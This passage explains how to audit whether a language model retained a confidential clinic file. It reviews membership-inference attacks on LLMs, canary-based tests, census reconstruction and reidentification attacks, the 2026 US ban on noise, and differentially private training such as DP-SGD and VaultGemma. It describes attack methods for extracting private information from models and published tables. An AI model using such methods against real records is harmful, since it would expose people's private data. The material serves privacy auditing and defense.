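For a time, membership attacks on large language models seemed to work well, with reported AUCs of around 0.8. Many of these results came from test sets like WikiMIA, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The dates made it easy to be sure which articles a model had trained on, but they also made it possible to identify non-members from their content alone, since an article about a 2023 hurricane or referendum can't be from 2016. Wang and colleagues describe work by Das and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without access to any language model. It detected 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best actual attack on a language model in the same test.

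Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates by running five attacks on the Pythia models with the training and test portions of the Pile, the public collection of text on which those models were trained. Except on computer code from GitHub, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, the largest of which had 12 billion weights. They attribute this partly to the fact that developers pretrain large models on an enormous amount of text, with roughly one pass over it. On other models trained with several passes over their data, the attacks did better with each additional pass.

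Duan and colleagues also found that the text of members and non-members overlapped. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the "unseen" Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub the figure was 77%. Failing to detect near-copies of training documents may matter more for privacy. When the researchers changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training document, the attacks confidently classed the result as a non-member. An auditor who tests the clinic's records in a slightly different format from the one in the training folder might be falsely reassured in the same way.

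Comparing training and test text from the same source can still be unfair, because developers often remove duplicates from the two portions in different ways. On some of the resulting test sets, a word-counting classifier has reached an AUC of 0.86 without using the audited model at all. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a copy of a model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the text the model has already processed and the text still to come should differ only by chance. Word-based classifiers could not tell the two apart, and none of six published attacks could do so to a statistically significant degree on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

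### Strong attacks at scale

These failures left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models retained too little to detect. Most of the attacks had used at most one reference model, because training many large models is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack.

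LiRA clearly did better than guessing, so the models retained something detectable. But with one pass over a typical amount of data, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Its results for many individual records were also unstable, since changing the random order of the training data could turn a detected member into a missed one.

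Repetition raised the AUC much higher, in one model from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. This is the more relevant result for the clinic, whose file went into a fine-tuning run.

In a case very close to the clinic's, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached made-up patient identifiers to real clinical case reports and fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis. They then tested whether the models favoured the right diagnosis when given only the identifier. Across this and two other collections, training examples kept getting easier to detect long after the models had stopped improving on new examples, and detection levelled off only after roughly ten times as many passes through the data. Smaller training sets and larger training steps also made detection easier. Ending training when the models stopped improving removed much of the signal, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable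 details, and private information tends to be of this kind.

Their method needs only two models. The researchers split the data in half, train one model on each half, and use each as the reference for the other. Anything both models learn cancels out, and what remains is specific to the records only one model trained on. For the clinic, this would take much less compute than running LiRA with 128 reference models, though a single reference isn't enough to measure how much a record's loss varies by chance.

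### A coin flip for every document

The most carefully controlled test so far is a randomized experiment on OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, published its training data and the exact order in which the model processed them. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of pretraining that covers 50 billion tokens. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to replace some of the original text and left the other out. The institute's own run, which used the same data except for the insertions, served as the control.

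The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which a document new to the model was inserted once. In 85.4% of them, the model's predictions improved more on the inserted document than on its partner, compared with 50% expected by chance. A single exposure therefore had a measurable effect across the group. However, the difference averaged only about 0.03 bits per token and varied by more than that from pair to pair. With the institute's run as the reference model, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but detected just 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Standard attacks without a reference model did little better than guessing.

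When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, the same attack found 52% of the inserted posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The posts were short and formulaic, and their scores varied less. The clinic's rows are also short and formulaic, so the low average may understate the risk to them.

Repetition again mattered a great deal:

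| Times the paper was in training | Share detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These percentages are rough, since each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs.

Banaei and colleagues also tracked how the trace faded by saving copies of the model throughout the run. Documents inserted near the beginning had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. But the training steps were larger early on, so those documents had a higher peak and finished about as detectable as those inserted late. Turning the model into a chat assistant afterwards left 89% of the average effect in place. A company therefore can't assume that later training has erased a confidential file.

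A broader comparison found similar results for larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, matching members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, and the simple zlib correction was one of the attacks that reached it. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by as much as 0.42. Even 0.68 may overstate how well the attacks work, since Banaei and colleagues, who also matched documents on how hard they were to predict, got only 0.517 from the zlib correction.

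### Testing a whole file

Evidence that is inconclusive for one record can be strong for a collection. In the coin-flip experiment, the difference between an inserted document and its partner was smaller than the random variation between pairs. Averaging over several pairs divides that variation by the square root of the number of pairs, so with 13 pairs the average difference is about 2.6 times the remaining variation. Banaei and colleagues found that a test on 13 pairs would detect training on the inserted documents about 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

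The clinic has 1,000 records, so it could probably establish that the model had trained on its file even if it couldn't show this for any particular patient's record. This would settle a dispute with a company that denied using the file. It would be less useful to a patient who wanted to know about her own record.

The number of records needed depends heavily on the reference model. A model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different random order worked almost as well as the exact twin, and the test needed 14 pairs. With the saved copy from just before the stage began, which anyone can download, the test needed 87. Rerunning the clinic's fine-tuning without the file should give a much sharper test than using the obvious reference, the base model from before fine-tuning, which corresponds to that saved copy.

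Adding more records doesn't help if the comparison group is wrong. Scientific papers that were never inserted also became easier for the model to predict because it had trained on similar papers, and this improvement was larger than the extra effect of inserting a paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which had been used in training, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A clinic that compared its records with ordinary web pages could make the same mistake and detect only that the model had trained on medical records of some kind.

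### The missing non-members

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) turn this weakness into a general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They consider someone who wants to convince a judge that a commercial model trained on their data. The accuser must show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the model hadn't trained on the data. Measuring that rate directly means retraining the model many times without the data, and an outsider has neither the full training set nor the money. Accusers instead run the test on other texts they know were not in training. But that only measures how often the test is wrong about those texts, and the model might behave unusually on the disputed text for some other reason.

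Choosing better comparison texts helps only up to a point. Texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date differ less, but the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of them were in the training data. Other researchers have suggested that an author compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. In reply, Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction mention him. Publishing a text changes the rest of the training data, so leaving out only that text doesn't recreate the data that would exist if it had never been published.

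A developer can also dispute a finding with its own training logs. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* showed that a developer can forge a log in which the model appears to have trained without the disputed record. An auditor who relies on training logs therefore needs some assurance that the developer wrote them during the training run and hasn't altered them since.

The best answer to the objection is to plant records at random before training. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher ranks the real number by loss against all the others it could have drawn, as in the exposure calculation. These unused numbers are the comparable non-members that other tests lack. If the model's training did not depend on which number was drawn, the real one is equally likely to be anywhere in the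 ranking. The chance that it is among the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is then at most *k*/*N*. If the publisher counts a rank in the top million of a billion as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, and the test requires no retraining.

The clinic's random identifiers meet this standard too, provided they appear nowhere else. If they were also on invoices that somebody posted online, a high rank would show only that the model had trained on one source or the other. Diagnoses and doctors' notes aren't random, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. An organisation whose files contain no random numbers could add some fictitious people with random details, but it has to do so before the file leaks. Detecting one would show that the model had trained on the file, but not how much it retained about the real people.

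In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical correction for data that nobody randomized. They compare the coin-flip design to a randomized drug trial and their own to an observational study, in which researchers adjust for differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't. The auditor first estimates, from the text alone, how likely each record is to have been in the training data. A correct guess counts for little if the text gives the answer away, as when a book mentions events after the cutoff date. Any success the attack has beyond what the text alone explains is evidence of retention, which the method converts into a lower bound on privacy loss. In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, the corrected test still found leakage. The test depends on a good estimate of how records in the training data differ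 from those outside it, and it loses power when the two groups have little in common. It would therefore work for the clinic only if the clinic had similar patient records that it knew were never in the training folder.

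## The census view: what an outsider learns beyond what could be guessed

Statistical agencies have dealt with a version of the clinic's problem for decades. They collect people's answers under a promise of confidentiality and then publish figures computed from those answers, so every publication reveals a little about those people. Statisticians call the methods for limiting this statistical disclosure control. An agency wants to know whether its tables let an outsider learn something about a person that the outsider could not have guessed anyway. It doesn't count it as a failure that the tables would look slightly different without her, since any total changes by one when somebody drops out. By this standard, an AI model retains a record to the extent that access to the model improves an outsider's guesses about the person in the record.

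### What counts as disclosure

Identity disclosure happens when an outsider works out which record belongs to a named person. Attribute disclosure happens when the outsider learns a fact about that person, with or without finding her record. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of data showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer. An outsider can't tell which record belongs to which man, but anyone who knows one of the men can learn from the data that he has cancer.

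Statisticians also describe inferential disclosure, in which people use a general pattern in published statistics to make more reliable guesses about individuals. For example, the large studies that linked smoking to cancer may have raised insurance rates for smokers, including those who took no part. Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, argue that this does not breach confidentiality. Agencies publish statistics so that people can learn such patterns, and a smoker could not have avoided the inference by staying out of the study.

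To judge the risk, an agency describes an intruder, a person or organisation with a particular aim and knowledge. Jarmin and colleagues recommend considering several intruders. A large online retailer already has most people's addresses and would learn nothing from a file of addresses, but a prying neighbour might learn something. In the clinic's case, an insurer that holds a patient's identifier could ask the model about it, but a neighbour who knows only the patient's name could do nothing with a file that doesn't contain names.

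There are also several ways to measure the risk. Suppose the insurer knows that 1% of adults have the disease and, after querying the model, estimates a 60% chance that a certain patient has it. That 60% is the absolute risk. Relative risk compares it with a baseline, the estimate the insurer could have made otherwise. If the baseline is the insurer's estimate before querying the model, the gain is 59 percentage points. But 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, and the insurer could have learned this from a model trained on the other 999 records. With that model as the baseline, the gain is 50 points, and only those 50 points come from the patient's own record.

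Jarmin and colleagues favour the last comparison, between the world with the person's record and the world without it. Absolute risk can be high even when nothing has leaked. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white in the 2020 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that anyone can therefore guess a resident's race with 96.7% confidence, even if the resident never returned a census form.

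A poorly chosen baseline causes the same confusion. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describe an attack on a file of professions that predicts construction workers' sex with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, an attacker could do as well by always answering "male", so comparing the attack with a coin flip makes it look more alarming than it is.

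### Protecting a table, and getting around the protection

Many agencies set a minimum cell count, such as five people, and suppress (withhold) any figure below it. A suppressed figure can sometimes be worked out from the published ones. If an agency reports that a town's three clinics have 40 patients with a disease in total, with 25 at one clinic and 13 at another, anyone can work out that the third has 2. The agency therefore has to withhold a second clinic's figure as well, which is called complementary suppression.

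Agencies can also coarsen a table by rounding its figures or grouping ages into bands. They can swap the locations of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, so an unusual family in a table may really live in another neighbourhood. Or they can add noise, which means raising or lowering the figures by small random amounts.

A minimum count doesn't protect against differencing, which means subtracting one published figure from another. Suppose a clinic reports that 8 of its 20 patients in a village have a disease, and a separate report on patients under 80 gives 7 of 19. Both counts meet a minimum of five, but subtracting one report from the other shows that the only patient aged 80 or over has the disease. The intruder may also be one of the people counted. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, mention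 a block with two residents whose average age is 35. Either resident can subtract their own age from the combined 70 to get the other's.

### Rebuilding the records

Reconstruction extends this idea to many tables at once. In an example adapted from the same article, an agency reports that a block has three residents with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. The median of three ages is the middle one, so somebody is exactly 30. The three ages add up to 3 × 44 = 132, which leaves 102 years for the other two. If the youngest resident is *a*, the ages are:

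a, 30, 102 − a

The youngest can be anything from 0 to 30, so there are 31 possibilities, from (0, 30, 102) to (30, 30, 72).

A second table might count residents by age band and show one person aged 22 to 24 and one aged 75 to 79. The first band leaves only 22, 23 and 24 for *a*. If *a* were 22, the oldest resident would be 80, which is outside the second band. Two possibilities remain, (23, 30, 79) and (24, 30, 78). If a third table gives the mean age of the block's two married residents as 54, their ages add up to 108. Only 30 and 78 have that sum, so the residents are 24, 30 and 78, and the 24-year-old is unmarried. Together, the tables give every resident's age and marital status, even though none of them lists individual people.

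With more people and more tables, a computer does the same work. Each published count becomes an equation that the unknown records must satisfy, and the computer searches for records that satisfy all the equations.

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this is a general problem. They considered a database with one yes-or-no secret per person, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". If the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, the attacker can recover almost the whole database by asking about random groups. This takes only moderately more questions than there are people.

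This works because a wrong reconstruction soon contradicts the answers. Suppose a candidate list of the clinic's 1,000 diagnoses is wrong about 100 patients. For a random half of the patients, the number of "yes" diagnoses on that list will typically differ from the true number by about 5 or more. If the clinic's answers are never off by more than 1 or 2, asking for the true number in a few random halves will rule the list out. An agency can defend against this by giving less accurate answers or fewer of them, but either makes the statistics less useful. The figures on the Medicare portal were also aggregates, so their sensitivity depends on the size of the groups and on what else had been published.

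### The attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau tested whether this would work on a real census. It had published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 count, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. It considered the individual records behind these tables too sensitive to release, even after swapping. Researchers could get only a 10% sample, which gave locations no more precisely than areas of 100,000 people. The Bureau put no such restrictions on the tables because it assumed that combining people's records into totals protected them enough.

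Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Some blocks were simple enough to work out by hand. Three tables were enough to show that the only resident of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, they used commercial software that solves systems of equations in whole numbers.

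They then calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution. For those blocks, an attacker using only public data could therefore be certain of having an exact copy of the Bureau's file, with ages in bands. It would be a copy of the file after swapping, so a few records would have the wrong location. Nationwide, at most about a fifth of the reconstructed records could differ from the file.

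Rebuilt records have no names. To add them, the simulated attacker took a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and ages, looked for a rebuilt record that matched each person's block, sex and age, and copied that record's race and ethnicity onto the list. The team tried this with commercial data bought around 2010, and again with a list taken from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent information.

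The perfectly reconstructed blocks included 3.4 million people who were the only person of their sex and age band in their block and who differed from the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. With the better list, the attack found a match for 2.42 million of them, and 2.30 million of those matches, or 95%, were correct. Swapping had protected most of the rest by moving their records elsewhere. With the commercial list, which was out of date or wrong for many people, the attack was also right 95% of the time, but it reached only about 560,000 people.

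### Chance, ambiguity and the Bureau's reply

The Bureau had first presented this work in 2019 with much cruder figures, which critics disputed. It said it could correctly reconstruct 46% of the population and put names to 17%. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study historical census data, replied in 2021 that chance could explain the result. They assigned characteristics at random according to national statistics and matched a similar share of real people. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) shows with a simpler comparison that guessing everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block did at least as well as the Bureau's attack.

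Abowd and colleagues concede that, for the country as a whole, the attack does little or no better than a simple guess. With the commercial list, the attack was right 41.2% of the time and the guess 45.9%. With the better list, the attack was right 77.9% of the time and the guess 76.6%. Most people resemble their neighbours, so a guesser who knows the neighbourhood is usually right. The Bureau replies that confidentiality matters most for people who don't resemble their neighbours. Among the 2.42 million people matched in this vulnerable group, the attack was right 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing the block's most common combination and 20% for guessing at random in proportion to the block's mix.

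The 2.5% isn't a meaningful baseline, because the Bureau selected these people for being different from the majority and such a guess is bound to fail on them. The 20% is fairer, though probably still too low. The attacker knows each person's name, and surnames give clues to race and ethnicity, but Abowd and colleagues didn't use surnames in either the attack or the guesses. Guesses that used them would narrow the gap, but surnames alone seem unlikely to close it.

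Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, both specialists in disclosure control, raised a different objection, that an attacker can't know which set of records is real if many sets fit the published tables. The calculation of how far solutions can differ shows that this objection doesn't apply to the 70% of blocks with only one solution, but still applies to the others to varying degrees.

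*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) tried to get around the ambiguity by running a randomized reconstruction many times and ranking records by how often they came up. The top-ranked records were very likely to be in the real data, and the attack beat guesses based on detailed knowledge of the local population. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), including Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, reran the attack in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*. They report that the top-ranked records were the most common ones, shared by dozens or hundreds of people, and that the attack missed unique records. They add that the Bureau's 2010 swapping targeted unique households, so a unique record in the tables is more likely than others to be in the wrong place.

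These are good objections to using that ranking to find people at risk. They are weaker against the Bureau's own attack, in which 95% of the matches for unique people were correct despite the swapping. The example of the ten men with cancer also shows that sharing a record with others protects a person's identity but not always the facts about them.

Christopher Kenny and colleagues argued in 2021 that the noise planned for the 2020 census would harm redistricting without preventing anyone from predicting people's race. Abowd and colleagues replied that such predictions rely largely on general patterns, as in Lincoln County, and that no agency should try to prevent them.

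The critics were right about the early headline figures, and the Bureau changed its analysis as a result. The remaining finding is strong but applies to a small group, under 1% of the population even with the better list, and there is still disagreement about how much it matters. Many people don't regard their race as a secret. Abowd and colleagues chose race as an illustration and say that the same method could reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage or whether a child is adopted, though they did not test this.

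### The 2020 system and what it cost

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what is published. As Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) describe in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, the system first adds random noise to the counts, then adjusts them to be consistent with certain figures that must be exact. These include each state's population, which the constitution requires, and the number of housing units in each block. The exact figures have no protection of their own, and Bailie and colleagues show that they weaken the privacy guarantee in ways that are hard to express as a single number.

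Abowd and colleagues applied the new system and two strengths of swapping to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. The results below are for the same 3.4 million vulnerable people and the better list of names:

| Protection or guessing method | Right when a match was found | People correctly inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 95.2% | 2.30 million |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 97.4% | 3.11 million |
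| Swapping 50% of homes | 77.9% | 1.57 million |
| 2020 system | 21.8% | 0.15 million |
| Guessing by the block's mix, without the attack | 20.2% | 0.49 million |

Under the 2020 system, the attack was hardly more reliable than guessing. Swapping half the country's homes still left the attack right more than three-quarters of the time, and it made most of the statistics much less accurate than the 2020 system did. The team also considered returning to the 1980 census's suppression rules, which would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

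Sánchez and colleagues list impossible results in the data published under the 2020 system, such as blocks with more households than people, or with residents but no adults. They add that the Bureau itself advised against using figures for single blocks in any meaningful analysis. Abowd and colleagues maintain that the data are accurate enough for drawing districts, because each district contains many blocks and much of the noise cancels out. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on whether someone needs figures for a district or a single block.

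### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the use of noise. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), makes coarsening the preferred method, allows suppression as a last resort, and applies to all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the agency can't return to its 2010 methods.

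The department argues that its main duty is to give the public accurate and objective information. The Census Bureau adds that noise had raised concerns about whether the statistics could be trusted. Brookings reports in *What's the noise?* that supporters also find the older methods easier to understand. Readers can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, but they can't tell which figures noise has changed by three. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had been about to adopt noise for its company data, says aggregation and rounding now let it publish more data while still protecting the firms.

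Opponents answer that removing noise doesn't produce exact figures at the same level of detail. The Association of Public Data Users predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Some of the loss has already happened. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. Officials told a conference in August that they would have to stop publishing some data sets, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One said small groups are the hardest to protect and have also been hurt the most by the protections.

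Critics also object that the order took effect at once, with no chance for the public to comment (Georgetown CCF, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026). How much risk to accept is a legitimate political decision, but the order can't change what an attacker can calculate. Abowd and colleagues rebuilt the records behind the 2010 tables even though those tables grouped ages into bands at block level. Coarsening works if it removes enough detail overall, so the Bureau will probably have to publish much less about small areas. It plans to release a trial version of the new census tables in mid-2027.

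### Auditing a model as an agency audits a table

An auditor of the clinic's model could use most of this procedure. The auditor would name an intruder, such as the insurer with a patient's identifier, and report how much better the insurer guesses with the real model than with reference models trained without the patient's record.

The census dispute also shows why the auditor should report results for unusual patients separately. A model can expose most of the patients who have a disease while improving overall accuracy only modestly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, so a baseline that predicts "no" for everyone gets 900 diagnoses right. A model that predicts "yes" for 80 patients, 70 of them correctly, gets 960 right. This is a gain of six percentage points, but the model has exposed 70 of the 100 sick patients. Its "yes" predictions are right 87.5% of the time, while a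 patient picked at random has the disease 10% of the time. The auditor has to count the 10 false alarms as well, because a model that predicted "yes" for everyone would find all 100 sick patients without having retained anything.

Researchers have begun to measure leakage from published tables and trained models in the same way. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) attacked sets of tables that had fewer published figures than there were people in the data. They replaced each person's sensitive answer with a random one before computing the tables, so the attacker could not use general patterns to guess it and the baseline was known exactly. Their attack identified 14% of the true cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which shows that even a few tables can reveal some people's sensitive answers. Membership-inference researchers report the same kind of figure for models.

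A model differs from a census in that users can ask it anything, whereas an agency chooses its tables in advance. The agency can therefore check the complete list before publishing, and Abowd and colleagues could calculate from that list which blocks had only one solution. Jarmin and colleagues note that a data product that accurately answers an unlimited range of questions is mathematically equivalent to the confidential data itself. But the model's answers about a patient may be wrong, so it doesn't follow that the clinic's file can be recovered from it. However many questions an attacker asks, the answers can contain no more about the file than the weights do. Still, the auditor can't approve the answers one at a time, as an agency approves tables, and has to test the model as a whole.

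Statisticians learned from differencing that releases which are safe alone can be dangerous together, and the same applies to models. Auditing a model in isolation would miss what an intruder can learn by combining two models the company fine-tuned on the same folder, or by combining the clinic's model with the patient counts in its annual report.

The auditor must also decide what to leave out of the reference model's training data. Leaving out one patient's record measures what the model reveals about her, but treats the clinic's overall disease rate as a general pattern, because the other 999 records show it just as well. A clinic that considers the rate confidential would need a reference model trained without any of the file.

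## The view that only protection built into training can bound retention

Tests on a finished model give lower bounds on what it retains, and better attacks keep raising them. Proponents of formal privacy guarantees conclude that anyone handling confidential data needs an upper bound, which they look for in the training procedure. The protection therefore has to be in place before the data arrives.

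Differential privacy is the standard guarantee that can be built into training. Its proponents measure retention by how much a record's presence could have changed the outcome of training.

### The definition

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models, each with some probability. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* a dataset and *D′* the same dataset with one record removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models:

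Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. Adding or removing one record can therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus the small allowance δ.

The guarantee covers every attack because *S* can be any set of models. It could be the set that outputs a certain patient's identifier in response to a certain prompt. If a model trained without her record has a one in a million chance of being in that set, a model trained with it has a chance of at most e^ε in a million, plus δ. This holds even if nobody knows the prompt. Querying the model, publishing its weights or training it further on other data can't weaken the guarantee, because these steps don't use her record again.

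*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes δ as a failure probability. It should be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one of the clinic's 1,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1000.

### What epsilon means for a suspicion

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Studying the model multiplies these odds by the probability of getting this model with her record divided by the probability of getting it without her record. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, ignoring δ. At ε = 2 the cap is about 7.4, so the odds rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

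| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | A 1% suspicion becomes at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

The same cap applies to membership inference. At ε = 2, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most 0.74% of members.

The diagnosis gets less protection than this. An insurer who already knows that the woman is in the file wants to know whether her entry is "yes" or "no". Changing that entry amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the cap applies twice and the odds can rise by a factor of 55. If 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the insurer's estimate of the chance that she has it could go from 10% to as much as 86%.

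All these limits compare the model with one trained without her record. They don't stop anyone from guessing her diagnosis from patterns in other people's records, and the census statisticians don't count such a guess as a breach either.

### Private training, step by step

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes its steps. The training program first draws a random batch of *B* examples.

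The program first computes a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the average. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), computing the separate gradients is the slowest part of the method.

It then clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

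With a clipping threshold of *C* = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. A row containing a random identifier tends to produce a long gradient because the model predicts the digits badly. Each gradient has to be clipped before averaging, because clipping only the average would limit the batch's total update but a single record could still account for most of it.

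Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise and divides by the batch size:

noisy average = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × *C*. One record can move the sum by at most *C*, which is 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The program then updates the weights with the noisy average as usual.

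Finally, the analysis has to total what all the training steps reveal, since each one reveals a little. Adding up a separate ε for each of 100,000 steps would give a uselessly large number. Better accounting gives a smaller total because the noise at each step is independent. If a record shifts the result by 0.01 standard deviations at each of 10,000 steps, the combined evidence is equivalent to a shift of one standard deviation, whereas simple addition would give 100. The total is lower still because the attacker doesn't know which random batches contained the record. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) credits the 2016 paper's accounting method with proving ε below 10 for an algorithm that earlier analysis could not show to be so private.

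The noise makes learning harder, especially for large models. With σ = 0.61, the combined noise on a billion weights has a length of about 19,000 × *C*. Dividing by a batch size of 1,000 leaves noise 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With a batch size of 518,000, the noise is 4% as long as that gradient. This is why Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post announcing Google's VaultGemma model, advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. The advice comes from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, in which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget under a privacy guarantee.

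Training can still succeed when the noise is larger than the gradient, because the noise points in a new direction at each step and much of it cancels out. But *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the noise grows relative to the gradient as a model's layers get wider. The paper's correction lets developers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a wider one, though its tests on language models went no larger than the GPT-2 family.

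### What counts as one record

The definition protects one record, and the developer decides what a record is. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one, so a record might hold a tenth of a report or a dozen emails.

At about 15 tokens a row, the clinic's file would fill about 15 such sequences. Each patient's row would fall in one or two of them, so the guarantee would protect each patient fairly well. It would give the file as a whole little protection, and the clinic might still be able to show that the model had trained on it.

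Copies of a record quickly weaken the guarantee. Removing all *k* copies from a dataset takes *k* steps, and each can multiply a probability by up to e^ε. The limit for all *k* copies is therefore e^(kε), and δ grows too. At ε = 2, a second copy raises the limit from 7.4 to 55, so a 1% suspicion could become 36%. With seven copies, the limit is 1.2 million. Che and colleagues proved that, when δ is zero, the exact limit on counterfactual memorization for two or more copies is somewhat lower than this calculation implies, but it still approaches the level that offers no protection as the number of copies grows.

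A developer can instead make a person the unit of protection. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, studied ways to protect all the examples one user contributes. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explains that the researchers applied the method only to fine-tuning, partly because the extra computation might make it impractical to train a full model privately. The developer also has to know which examples belong to the same person, and scraped web pages rarely show that.

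### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion weights, a seventieth as many as the Llama model that memorized *Harry Potter*. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, which is larger than usually advised. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, so it used each sequence about four times on average.

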